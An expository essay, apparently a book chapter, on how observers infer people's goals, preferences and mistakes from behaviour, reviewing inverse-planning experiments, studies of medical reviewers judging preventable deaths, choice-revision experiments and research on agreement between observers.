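The stories about John and the cycle path told participants what he wanted and what he knew. In everyday life, observers have to infer this from what people do. Cognitive scientists study this by showing participants a moving figure or a single choice and asking what the target wanted. Many of these experiments report correlations above 0.9, but most of those correlations are between a computer model's output and a group's average answer, so they don't show how well two observers agree.

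### How inverse planning works

Someone who makes a plan starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs the same calculation backwards, from what someone did to the goal. The observer assumes that the target acts roughly rationally, which here means usually taking cheap routes to the goal. For each possible goal, the observer works out how likely such a person would be to take the path observed. Bayes' rule then converts these likelihoods into a probability for each goal:

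P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal before the target moved. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a student leaves a building for either the café or the library. The café is 4 minutes away by the left path and 6 by the right. The library is 7 minutes away by the left path and 6 by the right. The student turns left.

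To allow for mistakes, these models usually make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is walking time here and β measures how reliably the target picks the quicker route. With β = 1, a student bound for the café turns left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. A student bound for the library turns left with probability e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁶), or 0.27. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, a left turn raises the probability that the student is going to the café to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

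An observer who makes other assumptions gets other answers from the same left turn:

| What the observer assumes | Probability that the student wants the café |
|---|---|
| β = 1, both goals equally probable beforehand | 77% |
| β = 1, but the student goes to the library nine days out of ten | 27% |
| β = 0.1, so the student hardly cares about distance | 54% |
| β = −1, so the student tends to take the longer way | 14% |

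The student in the last row is like the woman who craves cake and always acts against her cravings. Inverse planning gives an answer only because the observer has already supplied the priors, the costs and a value for β, and that value is a normative assumption.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched small circles move across a grid with a wall and three goals marked A, B and C. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway. Participants picked the goal that seemed most likely, then rated how likely the other two were by comparison.

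Participants' judgments about an alien's goal depended on routes that the alien had not taken. When it walked round the end of a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because it had to go round the wall to reach either. When the wall had a gap in the middle and the alien took the same path, they thought B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

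The researchers averaged the ratings and compared them with the predictions of several models. A model in which each alien has one fixed goal correlated with the averages at 0.82, and one in which the goal can change along the way reached 0.97. But a crude rule that takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved towards reached 0.96. The models make similar predictions for most of the animations, and most of the difference between them comes from a few clips with a gap in the wall. The 0.97 correlation is therefore weaker evidence for inverse planning than it seems, and the clips for which the models' predictions differ are more informative.

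The second experiment showed 16 people the whole path and asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model again did best, at 0.95, while the fixed-goal model fell to 0.57. The changing-goal model's best-fitting β also fell, from 2 to 0.5, as if participants now thought the aliens were less rational. Baker and colleagues suggest that a sentence in the instructions may have caused this, because it said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. The task was also harder, which could have had the same effect.

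In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its next one. Some aliens repeatedly passed through the same out-of-the-way square, like a commuter who stops for groceries on the way home. A model that allows for errands along the way correlated with people's average predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the changing-goal model. People treated a detour as an errand in this experiment but as a change of mind in another. Baker and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner who saw all the clips in each experiment would have made the same switch. The switch is therefore reasonable, but it means that two observers who have seen different amounts of a person's past may explain the same detour differently.

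A long enough list of errands can explain any path perfectly, so the model gives more complicated goals a lower prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a preference for simplicity does not help separate what a person wants from how rational that person is. It helps here because the researchers already assume that the alien plans sensibly, which leaves only the goal to infer.

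### Food trucks and false beliefs

A person who cannot see everything may walk towards something that isn't there, so an observer has to infer what the person believes and what they want together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots on campus. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Participants concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

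The model reaches the same conclusion by comparing many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what the student should do given what he can see from each square, and then how probable his actual walk would be. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at once, and one who liked Lebanese best would not have turned back.

Sixteen participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers also averaged over similar scenarios, grouping the 73 into seven types, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.91. A version of the model that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about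 zero for beliefs.

In a second experiment, 176 participants knew the student's preferences but saw only his path, not the three food carts. They rated how likely each of six arrangements of the carts was. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91. This suggests that people can use someone's behaviour to learn about the world as well as about the person, if they know what the person wants.

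Neither the maze paper nor the food-truck paper reports in its main text how well one participant's ratings matched another's. Both show standard errors, which indicate the precision of the average rating and shrink as the number of participants grows.

### Preferences from a single choice

The same reasoning applies when someone picks one thing over another, with what they give up taking the place of the distance they walk. Suppose a child chooses a bag with one toffee over a bag with three other sweets. Each of the other sweets is worth 1 to her, and toffee is worth 4 if she loves it or 1 if she has no special liking for it. With β = 1, she would take the toffee 73% of the time if she loved it and 12% of the time if she did not. An observer who began with even odds should then be 86% sure that she loves toffee. If she had instead chosen a bag with a toffee and two other sweets over a bag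 with a single sweet, the observer should be only 53% sure, because nearly any child would make that choice.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp had argued in a conference paper, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, that existing data were too coarse to test this account thoroughly. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern and colleagues (2017) had participants look at 47 choices that other people had made and rank them by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings were in line with those of a model that inverts decision-making, as in the toffee example. Ranking is a good test because participants have to judge how much each choice reveals, which depends on the alternatives, and can't simply name the item that the person took.

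### What a split-half ceiling measures

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with scenarios closer to ordinary social life than grids and bags of sweets. The 1,554 participants, who lived in the United States, read short stories about everyday situations in American settings. In one, Carissa and Josh go to a hot-dog stand at a basketball game and have only enough cash for one hot dog. They can leave without it, cut it in half with a knife, or take turns biting it.

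In the model, the value of each option to the pair is

desire × how far the option satisfies it − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ,

with a weight on each term. The risk is how far the option exposes each person to the other, in this case through saliva. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. If Carissa and Josh barely know each other and still share bites, they must have wanted the hot dog badly. If they are a couple, the same act reveals less about how hungry they were. Participants rated the pair's desire before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers analysed the change. Other experiments gave the desire and asked how close the two people were, or used stories about such things as sharing a blanket or confiding a secret.

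In the two experiments that gave the relationship in food stories, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.991. Chen and colleagues compare this with a split-half ceiling of 0.997. To calculate such a ceiling, researchers randomly divide the participants into two halves, average each half's ratings for every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random divisions, 10,000 in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), and average the correlations. It is called a ceiling because a model can hardly be expected to predict a group's averages much better than a similar group does.

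A split-half correlation measures how reliable an average is, so it rises with the number of people in each half. Chen and colleagues gathered about 20 answers to each version of each story and averaged over 16 stories, so each point behind the 0.997 is an average of about 320 answers, or 160 in each half.

Their supplementary tables make it possible to see what two single participants have in common. They divide the variation in individual answers into a part that depends on which version of which story a participant read and a part that arises among people who read exactly the same words. The first part was between 24% and 50% of the total:

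| What participants inferred | Food stories | Other stories |
|---|---|---|
| How much the pair wanted the thing | 37%, 42% | 44% |
| How close the pair were | 50%, 42% | 39% |
| How much effort the less intimate option took | 34%, 28% | 27%, 24% |

Each percentage comes from one experiment and can be read as an intraclass correlation for a single rater. In the first experiment on desire, the answers of two participants who read the same versions of the stories would correlate at about 0.37. The two would agree on which of two stories showed the larger change in desire about 62 times in 100. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two averages, each of 160 such participants' answers, would correlate at about 0.99, close to the reported ceiling.

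The individual figures may somewhat understate agreement. They measure the change between two ratings, so they include the noise in both, and some of the remaining variation may come from people placing the slider carelessly. Nobody rated the same story twice, as the York students did with faces, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would have lasted.

The model's advantage also depended on whether it was predicting average or individual answers. Chen and colleagues had registered, as their main test, how well the model predicted individual answers to stories not used to fit it, but they later made the correlation of averages their main measure. On the registered test, the model clearly beat one that ignores discomfort in only one of the three experiments in which participants inferred desire. After a later adjustment, it did better in all three, by small margins. The difference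 between the two models is clear in the averages, because the model without discomfort hardly responds to the relationship. Relationships seem to shape how Americans as a group interpret these acts, but knowing this helps little in predicting what any one observer will conclude about desire.

A split-half correlation can also be used to estimate how closely two individual raters agree. If R is the correlation between the halves and each half has k raters, the correlation between two single raters is about R / (k − (k − 1)R). In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched animations of moving figures, with 20 people rating each video. The paper reports a split-half correlation of 0.92 for judgements of the figures' goals. With ten raters in each half, the correlation between two individuals would be about 0.53. The paper concludes that participants "largely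 shared the same interpretations", which is true of the averages but too strong for a pair of individuals. Participants identified the figures' true goals with an accuracy of 0.78, so stable averages did not guarantee correct answers.

### When people depart from the model

A perfect inverse planner considers every plan that could lead to each goal, which human observers can't do when there are many plans. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, designed a task to show what people do instead. In their introductory example, a robot collects three parts to build a key that will open either an orange door or a green one. The robot's route passes parts that could make an orange key, but there is a shorter route to an orange key. A perfect inverse planner takes the shorter route into account and infers that the robot wants to open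 the green door. The researchers expected many people to miss the shorter route and choose the orange door.

In the experiment, 47 adults in Japan saw nine such puzzles, each showing part of the figure's path and four products it might be trying to make. Full inverse planning correlated with their average ratings at 0.765, compared with 0.916 for a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to predict from the moves so far. Full inverse planning did worse when the figure had more parts left to collect, and therefore more ways to continue.

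Nakahashi and Yamada chose the puzzles so that the two models would give different answers, so the gap between them is probably larger than it would be for everyday acts. Still, on complicated problems, a machine that infers goals by exact calculation may reach a conclusion that most human observers don't share, and the machine may be right. If people's consensus is the standard, even a correct conclusion of this kind will count as a mistake.

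The study is also one of the few to compare the model with each participant separately. Full inverse planning had an average correlation of 0.513 with individual participants' ratings, compared with 0.765 with their combined ratings. It fitted a few participants better than the rival model did, perhaps because they did find the shorter routes. When Nakahashi and Yamada fitted the strength of the preference for predictable plans to each participant separately, the rival model's average correlation rose to 0.738. This increase is weaker evidence of lasting differences between people than it seems, because a setting chosen to fit each person's answers can never fit those answers worse than a shared setting.

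### What the experiments fix in advance

All of these experiments limited the possible goals in advance. The mazes had three marked goals, and the puzzles had four possible products. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone make one move with blocks and rated which of two finished arrangements the person was aiming for.

A fixed list of possible goals makes agreement easier even for observers who think carefully. In the example of the student who turned left, a second observer might know of a bus stop 2 minutes away by the left-hand path and 6 by the right. A student bound for the bus would turn left with probability 0.98. If all three goals were equally probable beforehand, the second observer should give the bus stop 46%, the café 41% and the library 13%. The first observer, who has not thought of the bus, is 77% sure of the café.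 Both saw the same turn, assumed the same β and made no errors, yet they name different goals. An experimenter can remove this kind of disagreement by printing the possible goals on the screen.

Similarly, everyone can compare routes on a grid by counting squares, but an observer in the street does not know whether the student has a sore knee, enjoys the longer walk or wants to avoid someone on the other path. The experiments also make the target look sensible. Baker and colleagues told participants that the aliens were intelligent. In the food-truck study, they produced 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because the student's behaviour was not consistent with rational planning. Observers of real people also have to interpret those whose plans fail or who choose badly.

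Observers seem to agree more when fewer goals are plausible. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot cooperating to reach one of four coloured gems. Half of the participants also read what the human had said to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door, which often left only one or two plausible gems. The standard deviation between participants' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.188 without the request and 0.150 with it. The paper's model correlated with the average answers at 0.925 and 0.965 respectively. Both groups were given the same list of four gems, so the experiment does not show how much people would have differed without a list.

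Chen and colleagues went furthest in removing such limits. Earlier researchers had usually listed the possible actions themselves, whereas this team had a language model suggest what else the people in each story might have done and rate how much effort and risk each option involved. The computer model no longer depended on a fixed set of actions, but participants were still given the question to answer. When asked how much Carissa and Josh wanted the hot dog, they could tell from the question that the hot dog mattered. Someone who simply watched the pair walk away from the stand without buying anything would first have to guess whether their behaviour was about the hot dog, the cash, the game or each other.

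## Judging whether someone has made a mistake

People who read about Carissa and Josh could assume that they had acted sensibly, but real people also forget things, misjudge them and give in to temptation. Calling an act a mistake implies that the person wanted something else, so an observer can't identify a mistake without some idea of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't infer this from behaviour alone.

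*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine that assumes her choices roughly match her preferences will predict her next cigarette very well and infer that she values smoking. An observer who takes her regret seriously will conclude that she doesn't. They differ over which part of her behaviour is the mistake, even though they agree about everything she does.

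### Ignorance, temptation or preference

Evans and colleagues tested how people explain such behaviour using a small map of places to eat. A man sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The doughnut chain has another branch slightly nearer to where he started, so his route is inefficient even if he wanted a doughnut all along.

In one experiment, 31 people saw this path, knew nothing else about the man, and wrote down their own explanations. Three kinds were the most common:

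| Explanation | What he wanted | Did he make a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| He did not know that the nearer branch was open | A doughnut | Yes, he walked too far |
| He likes the farther branch better | A doughnut from that branch | No |
| He could not resist when he passed the shop | Lunch at the café | Yes, he went in |

Someone who wanted to help him would have to choose between these explanations. If the first is right, they should tell him about the nearer branch, but if the last is right, they should suggest a route that doesn't pass a doughnut shop. Two observers can therefore agree that he made a mistake and still give him opposite advice.

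Explanations based on ignorance or preference were more common than those based on temptation. In another experiment, people who knew that the man had accurate information and had already seen him take efficient routes to the café rated temptation highest. A second group, who saw him take a longer way round to the café, favoured the explanation that he was avoiding temptation. The 120 participants rated ready-made explanations instead of writing their own, which may account for some of the difference from the first result. Still, what observers know of a person's past and beliefs seems to affect whether they see a lapse or a preference.

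The paper's computer model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the time until it arrives. Suppose the man values lunch at the café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When he sets out, the café is 6 minutes away and the doughnut shop is 4 minutes away. The café is then worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2, so he heads for the café. When he is 1 minute from the doughnut shop and 3 from the café, the doughnut is worth 6/2, or 3, and the café 10/4, or 2.5. He goes in for a doughnut, although he did not expect to when he set out.

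With these distances, he will change his mind in this way only if the café is worth between 1.4 and 2 times as much to him as the doughnut. If it were worth less, he would have wanted the doughnut from the start, and if it were worth more, he would have walked past. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about what someone wants from a lapse, if it really was one.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw the man eat at the doughnut store twice and at the café once, and judged which he preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, so two randomly chosen participants would agree about half the time, as they would by guessing. The reported margin of error is 7 points, which puts an even split within range. With one answer from each of 50 people, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points.

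The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a good match to the group's answers, but it matches only because the group was divided. They also conclude that there is little support for the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the most valued one. The written explanations support this conclusion better than the third experiment does, since nearly half of the experiment's participants gave exactly the answer that counting visits would give. The paper's priorities for later work include finding a standard other than human judgements for testing such models.

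### Plans that fail

People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors and single-use keys. In one clip, a figure picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can no longer reach the blue gem.

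An ordinary inverse-planning model, which treats mistakes as random slips, still rated the red gem the most likely goal after the figure wasted its key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the figure searches for a plan only up to some limit, carries out the best partial plan it found, then searches again. A short-sighted planner who wants the blue gem might well head straight for it with too few keys, so their model correctly infers that the figure wanted the blue gem. The researchers hope that machines will learn how people fail to reach their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

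The evidence from people is limited. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten clips, six of which showed detours or failures, and judged the goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new model's and at 0.51 with the older model's. Five pilot participants also produced plans for the new model to interpret. Given the first three quarters of each plan, the model ranked the true goal first for 79% of plans in the maze and 73% in a task with lettered blocks.

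Zhi-Xuan and colleagues graph the spread of the eight observers' answers for one clip but do not report how well any two observers agreed. As in the other experiments of this kind, the observers chose from a short fixed list of goals, here the three gems.

### Doctors reviewing deaths

Doctors make similar judgements about real conduct when they review the records of patients who died in hospital and decide whether better care would have saved them. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine used two large studies based on such reviews to estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year.

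Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer questioned estimates of deaths from medical errors in a 2001 paper subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. The choice of cut-off changed the estimate almost fourfold. When one reviewer blamed a death on an error, the majority of that case's other reviewers almost always disagreed.

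Hayward and Hofer then adjusted for the disagreement between reviewers and left out patients who would probably have died within three months anyway. Together, these changes reduced the estimate from 6% to 0.5%, so the drop does not show the effect of disagreement alone.

Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician who had worked on one of the earlier studies, criticized the paper in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He points out that only 62 of the 111 patients had more than one review and only 29 had more than two, although some had as many as 14. The reviewers were not randomly assigned to cases, and the 6% amounted to about seven patients. He also suspects that by then many doctors wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people said. He thinks an error matters even if the patient was dying, because errors are studied to protect future patients.

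These are serious objections to the figure of 0.5%, but they do not make the reviewers any more consistent. Leape also notes that the 6% is remarkably close to the 8% found in the earlier study. But two studies can produce similar totals even if their reviewers would disagree about which deaths to count.

A larger Canadian study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), avoided some of these problems. It examined all 480 deaths at the Ottawa Hospital over three months. Doctors and nurses summarised each case without saying whether the care had been appropriate. Four doctors, chosen at random from a pool of 13, then rated how preventable the death was, from 0 to 100.

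Four fifths of the 1,920 ratings were exactly 0, and only 2.6% were above 50. The reliability of a single reviewer, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.14, lower than Kenny's figure of 0.2 for first impressions of strangers.

The paper reports a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the published single-reviewer reliability of 0.14 should give only about 0.39 for four reviewers, and an average of 0.68 would require a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.35. The two published figures cannot both be right on the usual assumptions, but agreement between single reviewers was poor whether the reliability was 0.14 or 0.35.

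Kobewka and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the deaths into two groups by their pattern of ratings. They called one group, 8.4% of the deaths, "possibly preventable". Even in this group, a reviewer had only a 25% chance of rating a death above 50, so two reviewers would both do so in about one in 16 cases.

Better rating scales have not solved the problem. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* compared a scale of verbal categories with a continuous one and found no clear gain in precision from the continuous scale. Some researchers try to improve reliability by training reviewers and having them consult experts. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a study of English hospitals, 67 experienced doctors received a day's training and discussed every apparently avoidable death with an expert. The discussions may well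 have prevented false alarms, but they also meant the final verdicts were not independent.

### Why disagreement inflates the count

Kobewka and colleagues explain that when preventable deaths are rare, reviewers' errors do not cancel out, so a hospital cannot count its preventable deaths correctly. Reviewers have far more chances to wrongly judge a death preventable than to miss a preventable one.

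Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and that each reviewer recognises half of these and wrongly blames an error for 5% of the other 980. A reviewer working alone would report 10 real cases and 49 false ones, or 59 in all, nearly three times the true number.

The total also depends on how the hospital combines the reviews. With three independent reviewers per death, it would count about 157 deaths if one vote were enough and about 17 if it required two. The second total is close to the true 20, but only because 7 false alarms offset most of the 10 missed cases.

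Two of these reviewers would agree on 90% of the deaths, but their kappa would be only about 0.07. When one blamed a death on an error, the other would do the same about one time in eight. Hayward and Hofer found a similar pattern. Real reviewers may also make the same mistakes as each other, which extra reviews would not remove. Every reviewer in Ottawa knew that the patient had died, and hindsight can make a harmless lapse look like the cause of death.

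A machine that looks for mistakes in everyday behaviour could have the same problem. If people usually do what they want, then even with a low rate of false alarms, many of the choices it flags as mistakes will be ones the person meant to make.

### People reviewing their own choices

The person who made a choice may be the best judge of whether it was a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage once changed a choice that conflicted with a principle of rational decision and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this kind of reflection in an experiment. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a principle and the person would not stand by it after understanding the conflict.

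The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first saw six principles, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to let each one choose between gambles on their behalf. These decisions could affect their pay, so they had a reason to answer sincerely. They endorsed the principles about 85% of the time. They then chose between actual gambles, which the researchers had picked because people's choices between them often break the principles. Finally, they saw each conflict between a choice and a principle they had endorsed, and could change either, both or neither.

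In one of the paper's examples, a participant chooses among three gambles. Black offers a 20% chance of $10, grey a 40% chance of $6, and white a 20% chance of $7. The participant picks black when all three are on offer, but grey when white is missing. This breaks the principle that removing an option someone did not choose should not change their choice.

Participants resolved 47% of the 468 conflicts by changing their choices to fit the principle. They dropped the principle in 13% of cases, left the conflict standing in 37%, and did something else in the remaining 3%. The results varied greatly between principles:

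| Principle, in plain words | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Do not switch because an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Do not switch because a part that both gambles share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
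| Mixing the same third gamble into both options should not change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble that is at least as likely to beat any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The overall 47% depends heavily on the last row, which accounts for over two fifths of the conflicts. If each principle counted equally, the figure would be 57%.

The result in the last row is the most surprising. The principle against taking a gamble that is worse in every respect was endorsed by 90% of participants, more than endorsed any other, yet they corrected fewer than a third of the choices that broke it. They may not have seen why the principle applied. Some may also have been tired, since participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance.

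Participants might also have changed their choices because they felt they ought to obey a rule on the screen. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Participants rarely endorsed these reversed rules. When they endorsed one but made choices that broke it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the real principles. But in an online experiment with 500 people, which tested only the principle about mixing gambles, the share was 31% for both the principle and its opposite.

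Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time and found that participants corrected their choices reliably more often for the real principle than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, those about disappearing options and about A, B and C. Finding no clear difference in the other four is not strong evidence that none exists. For the principle about repeated choices, for example, only 5% of participants had endorsed the opposite rule, so there was little to compare.

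Bayle and colleagues then tested the principle about disappearing options online with 451 people. On average, those with conflicts corrected 21% of their violations of the real principle and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The corresponding figures for the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. Online participants therefore still corrected more violations of the real principle, but they left most violations uncorrected. About half of them had also endorsed the opposite principle, which suggests that many did not understand what they were endorsing.

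Someone who leaves a choice uncorrected may reject the principle it breaks, or may not have understood that principle. Bayle and colleagues cite other experiments in which people kept breaking the principle about mixing gambles even after reading arguments for it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard such choices as mistakes.

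### Agreeing on the mistake but not on the want

Even when someone clearly admits a mistake, we may not know what they wanted. The participant who chose black from three gambles and grey from two can restore consistency by switching to grey in the first case or to black in the second. Everyone, including the participant, may agree that one of the choices was wrong without knowing which. An experimenter who wants to learn the preference therefore has to look at the revised choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use such a procedure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* to separate people's attitudes to risk from their mistakes.

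The medical studies avoid the problem by fixing the goal in advance. The Ottawa reviewers judged whether standard care would have allowed the patient to leave hospital alive, and nobody asked them what the treating doctor had been trying to do. One doctor might give too large a dose after misreading a label, and another might choose the same dose because the infection seems dangerous. If both patients died, reviewers could rate the deaths identically, although only the first doctor did something unintended. The figure of 0.14 therefore measures agreement about whether care fell short of a given goal, and agreement about the doctors' intentions could be higher or lower.

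Researchers using simple figures did ask observers what the target wanted, but they reported little about how far the observers agreed. The closest result to a measure of agreement is the even split over the café and the doughnut store. Nielsen and Rehbeck had people judge only their own choices. None of these studies had several observers judge both whether an act was a mistake and what the person had wanted, and then reported agreement on each. Researchers could do this with the man's walk to the doughnut shop by asking every observer both questions and counting how many of those who agree that he made a mistake also agree about where he wanted to eat.

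## Checking observers against the person they describe

Researchers can ask real people what they want or feel and compare their answers with what observers conclude. They could not do this with the man who went into the doughnut shop, because he was a figure on a map. Such comparisons test the second of Armstrong's two approximations, that an outside observer's estimate roughly matches the target's own. Most are about personality traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is, and far fewer are about goals or preferences.

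### What goes into an impression

Kenny's division of ratings into a target part, a perceiver part and a part for one perceiver's particular view of one target comes from the Social Relations Model. For a single rating, the model adds the parts up:

rating = overall average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect.

The perceiver and target effects are distances above or below the overall average. The relationship effect is what remains, and it is unique to the pair.

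Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rate how outgoing three of their colleagues are, from 1 to 10:

| | Dev | Eve | Finn | Observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Target's average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Ana gives Dev a 10. The overall average rating is 5. The ratings Ana gives average 1 point above that, and the ratings Dev receives average 2 points above it, so we would expect an 8. The other 2 points come from Ana's particular view of Dev.

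To compare the parts, we can square each effect and add up the squares over all nine ratings. The target effects contribute 24, the perceiver effects 6 and the relationship effects 18, which makes 48 in total. The target's share, Kenny's measure of consensus, is therefore a half, and the unique part makes up three eighths. (With so few ratings, even the averages owe something to luck. The usual correction lowers the target's share here to about 36%.)

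Researchers separate the unique part from careless answers by repeating the question, as with the York students' faces, or by asking several questions about the same trait. The unique part is often the largest. Kenny puts it at 42% of the variation in trait ratings and 57% of the variation in how much people like each other.

Consensus rises from about 0.20 among strangers to about 0.40 among long-time acquaintances of the target. In Kenny's model, strangers agree only because they share stereotypes, and long-time acquaintances agree only because they have seen what the target is like. If this is right, the level of consensus alone is not enough to tell how much of it reflects the target.

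People who share values can still disagree about who lives up to them. In 2013, Benjamin Meagher and Kenny asked active members of Christian churches how much they saw each fellow group member as a spiritual model, someone they would want to emulate. The target, meaning the person being rated, accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings, and the relationship between rater and target accounted for 60%.

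These unique views are less stable than the shared ones. When strangers met for an hour on each of four days, their unique views correlated at 0.76 from one day to the next, compared with 0.98 for the target effects. Among people who knew each other fairly well, unique views correlated at only 0.28 over nearly six months. An observer's unique view may therefore mix passing impressions with real knowledge of the target. Separating the two requires evidence about the target that is independent of the ratings.

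### The same person at home and at work

Observers may also disagree because they have seen different sides of the target. In *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups*, Malloy, Albright and colleagues (1997) studied 31 young adults, who each nominated three relatives, three friends and three coworkers. Informants from different groups had never met. Within each group, everyone rated everyone else on five traits, such as how courteous or anxious they were.

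The target accounted for 30% to 34% of the variation in each kind of group. But the shared view in one group did not predict the shared view in another well. The correlation was 0.14 between coworkers and family, 0.25 between family and friends, and 0.34 between friends and coworkers. The targets expected more agreement, as their predictions of how each group would rate them correlated at over 0.7 between groups.

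People may behave differently in different company, or relatives and coworkers may interpret the same behaviour differently. Malloy and colleagues favour the first explanation because their participants came from similar backgrounds. On that view, a woman's family and her coworkers could both be right about what they had seen, and an engineer who relied on either group's consensus would learn only part of the truth about her. Malloy and colleagues also describe an earlier study by David Funder and colleagues that found a similar gap. Ratings from two informants who knew the target from the same setting correlated at about 0.44, compared with about 0.25 for two informants from different settings. Informants who had met each other agreed hardly more than those who had not, so gossip does not seem to explain much of the agreement.

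The targets also rated themselves. On average, their self-ratings correlated at 0.35 with the shared view of their coworkers, 0.34 with that of their friends and 0.43 with that of their families. With only 31 targets, the higher figure for families could easily be due to chance. Each shared view combines the ratings of three people, so a single informant would normally agree less closely with the target.

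### What authors felt and what readers saw

Emotions resemble wants and intentions more than traits do, because emotions change with the situation and the person feeling them has some direct access to them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year. The users marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or chose "neutral". This produced 729 posts labelled by the people who wrote them.

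Six other people then labelled each post using the same list of emotions. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. The researchers took a majority vote on each emotion and compared it with the author's label. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. Anger, love and sadness were among the easiest to recognise, and relief and approval were among the hardest.

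Some of the errors were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, the kappas for human readers rose, but only to between roughly 0.15 and 0.6, so readers also missed the general kind of emotion quite often. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in a short, cheerful sentence and chose love, excitement and optimism as its emotions. A reader has little chance of guessing all three from that sentence.

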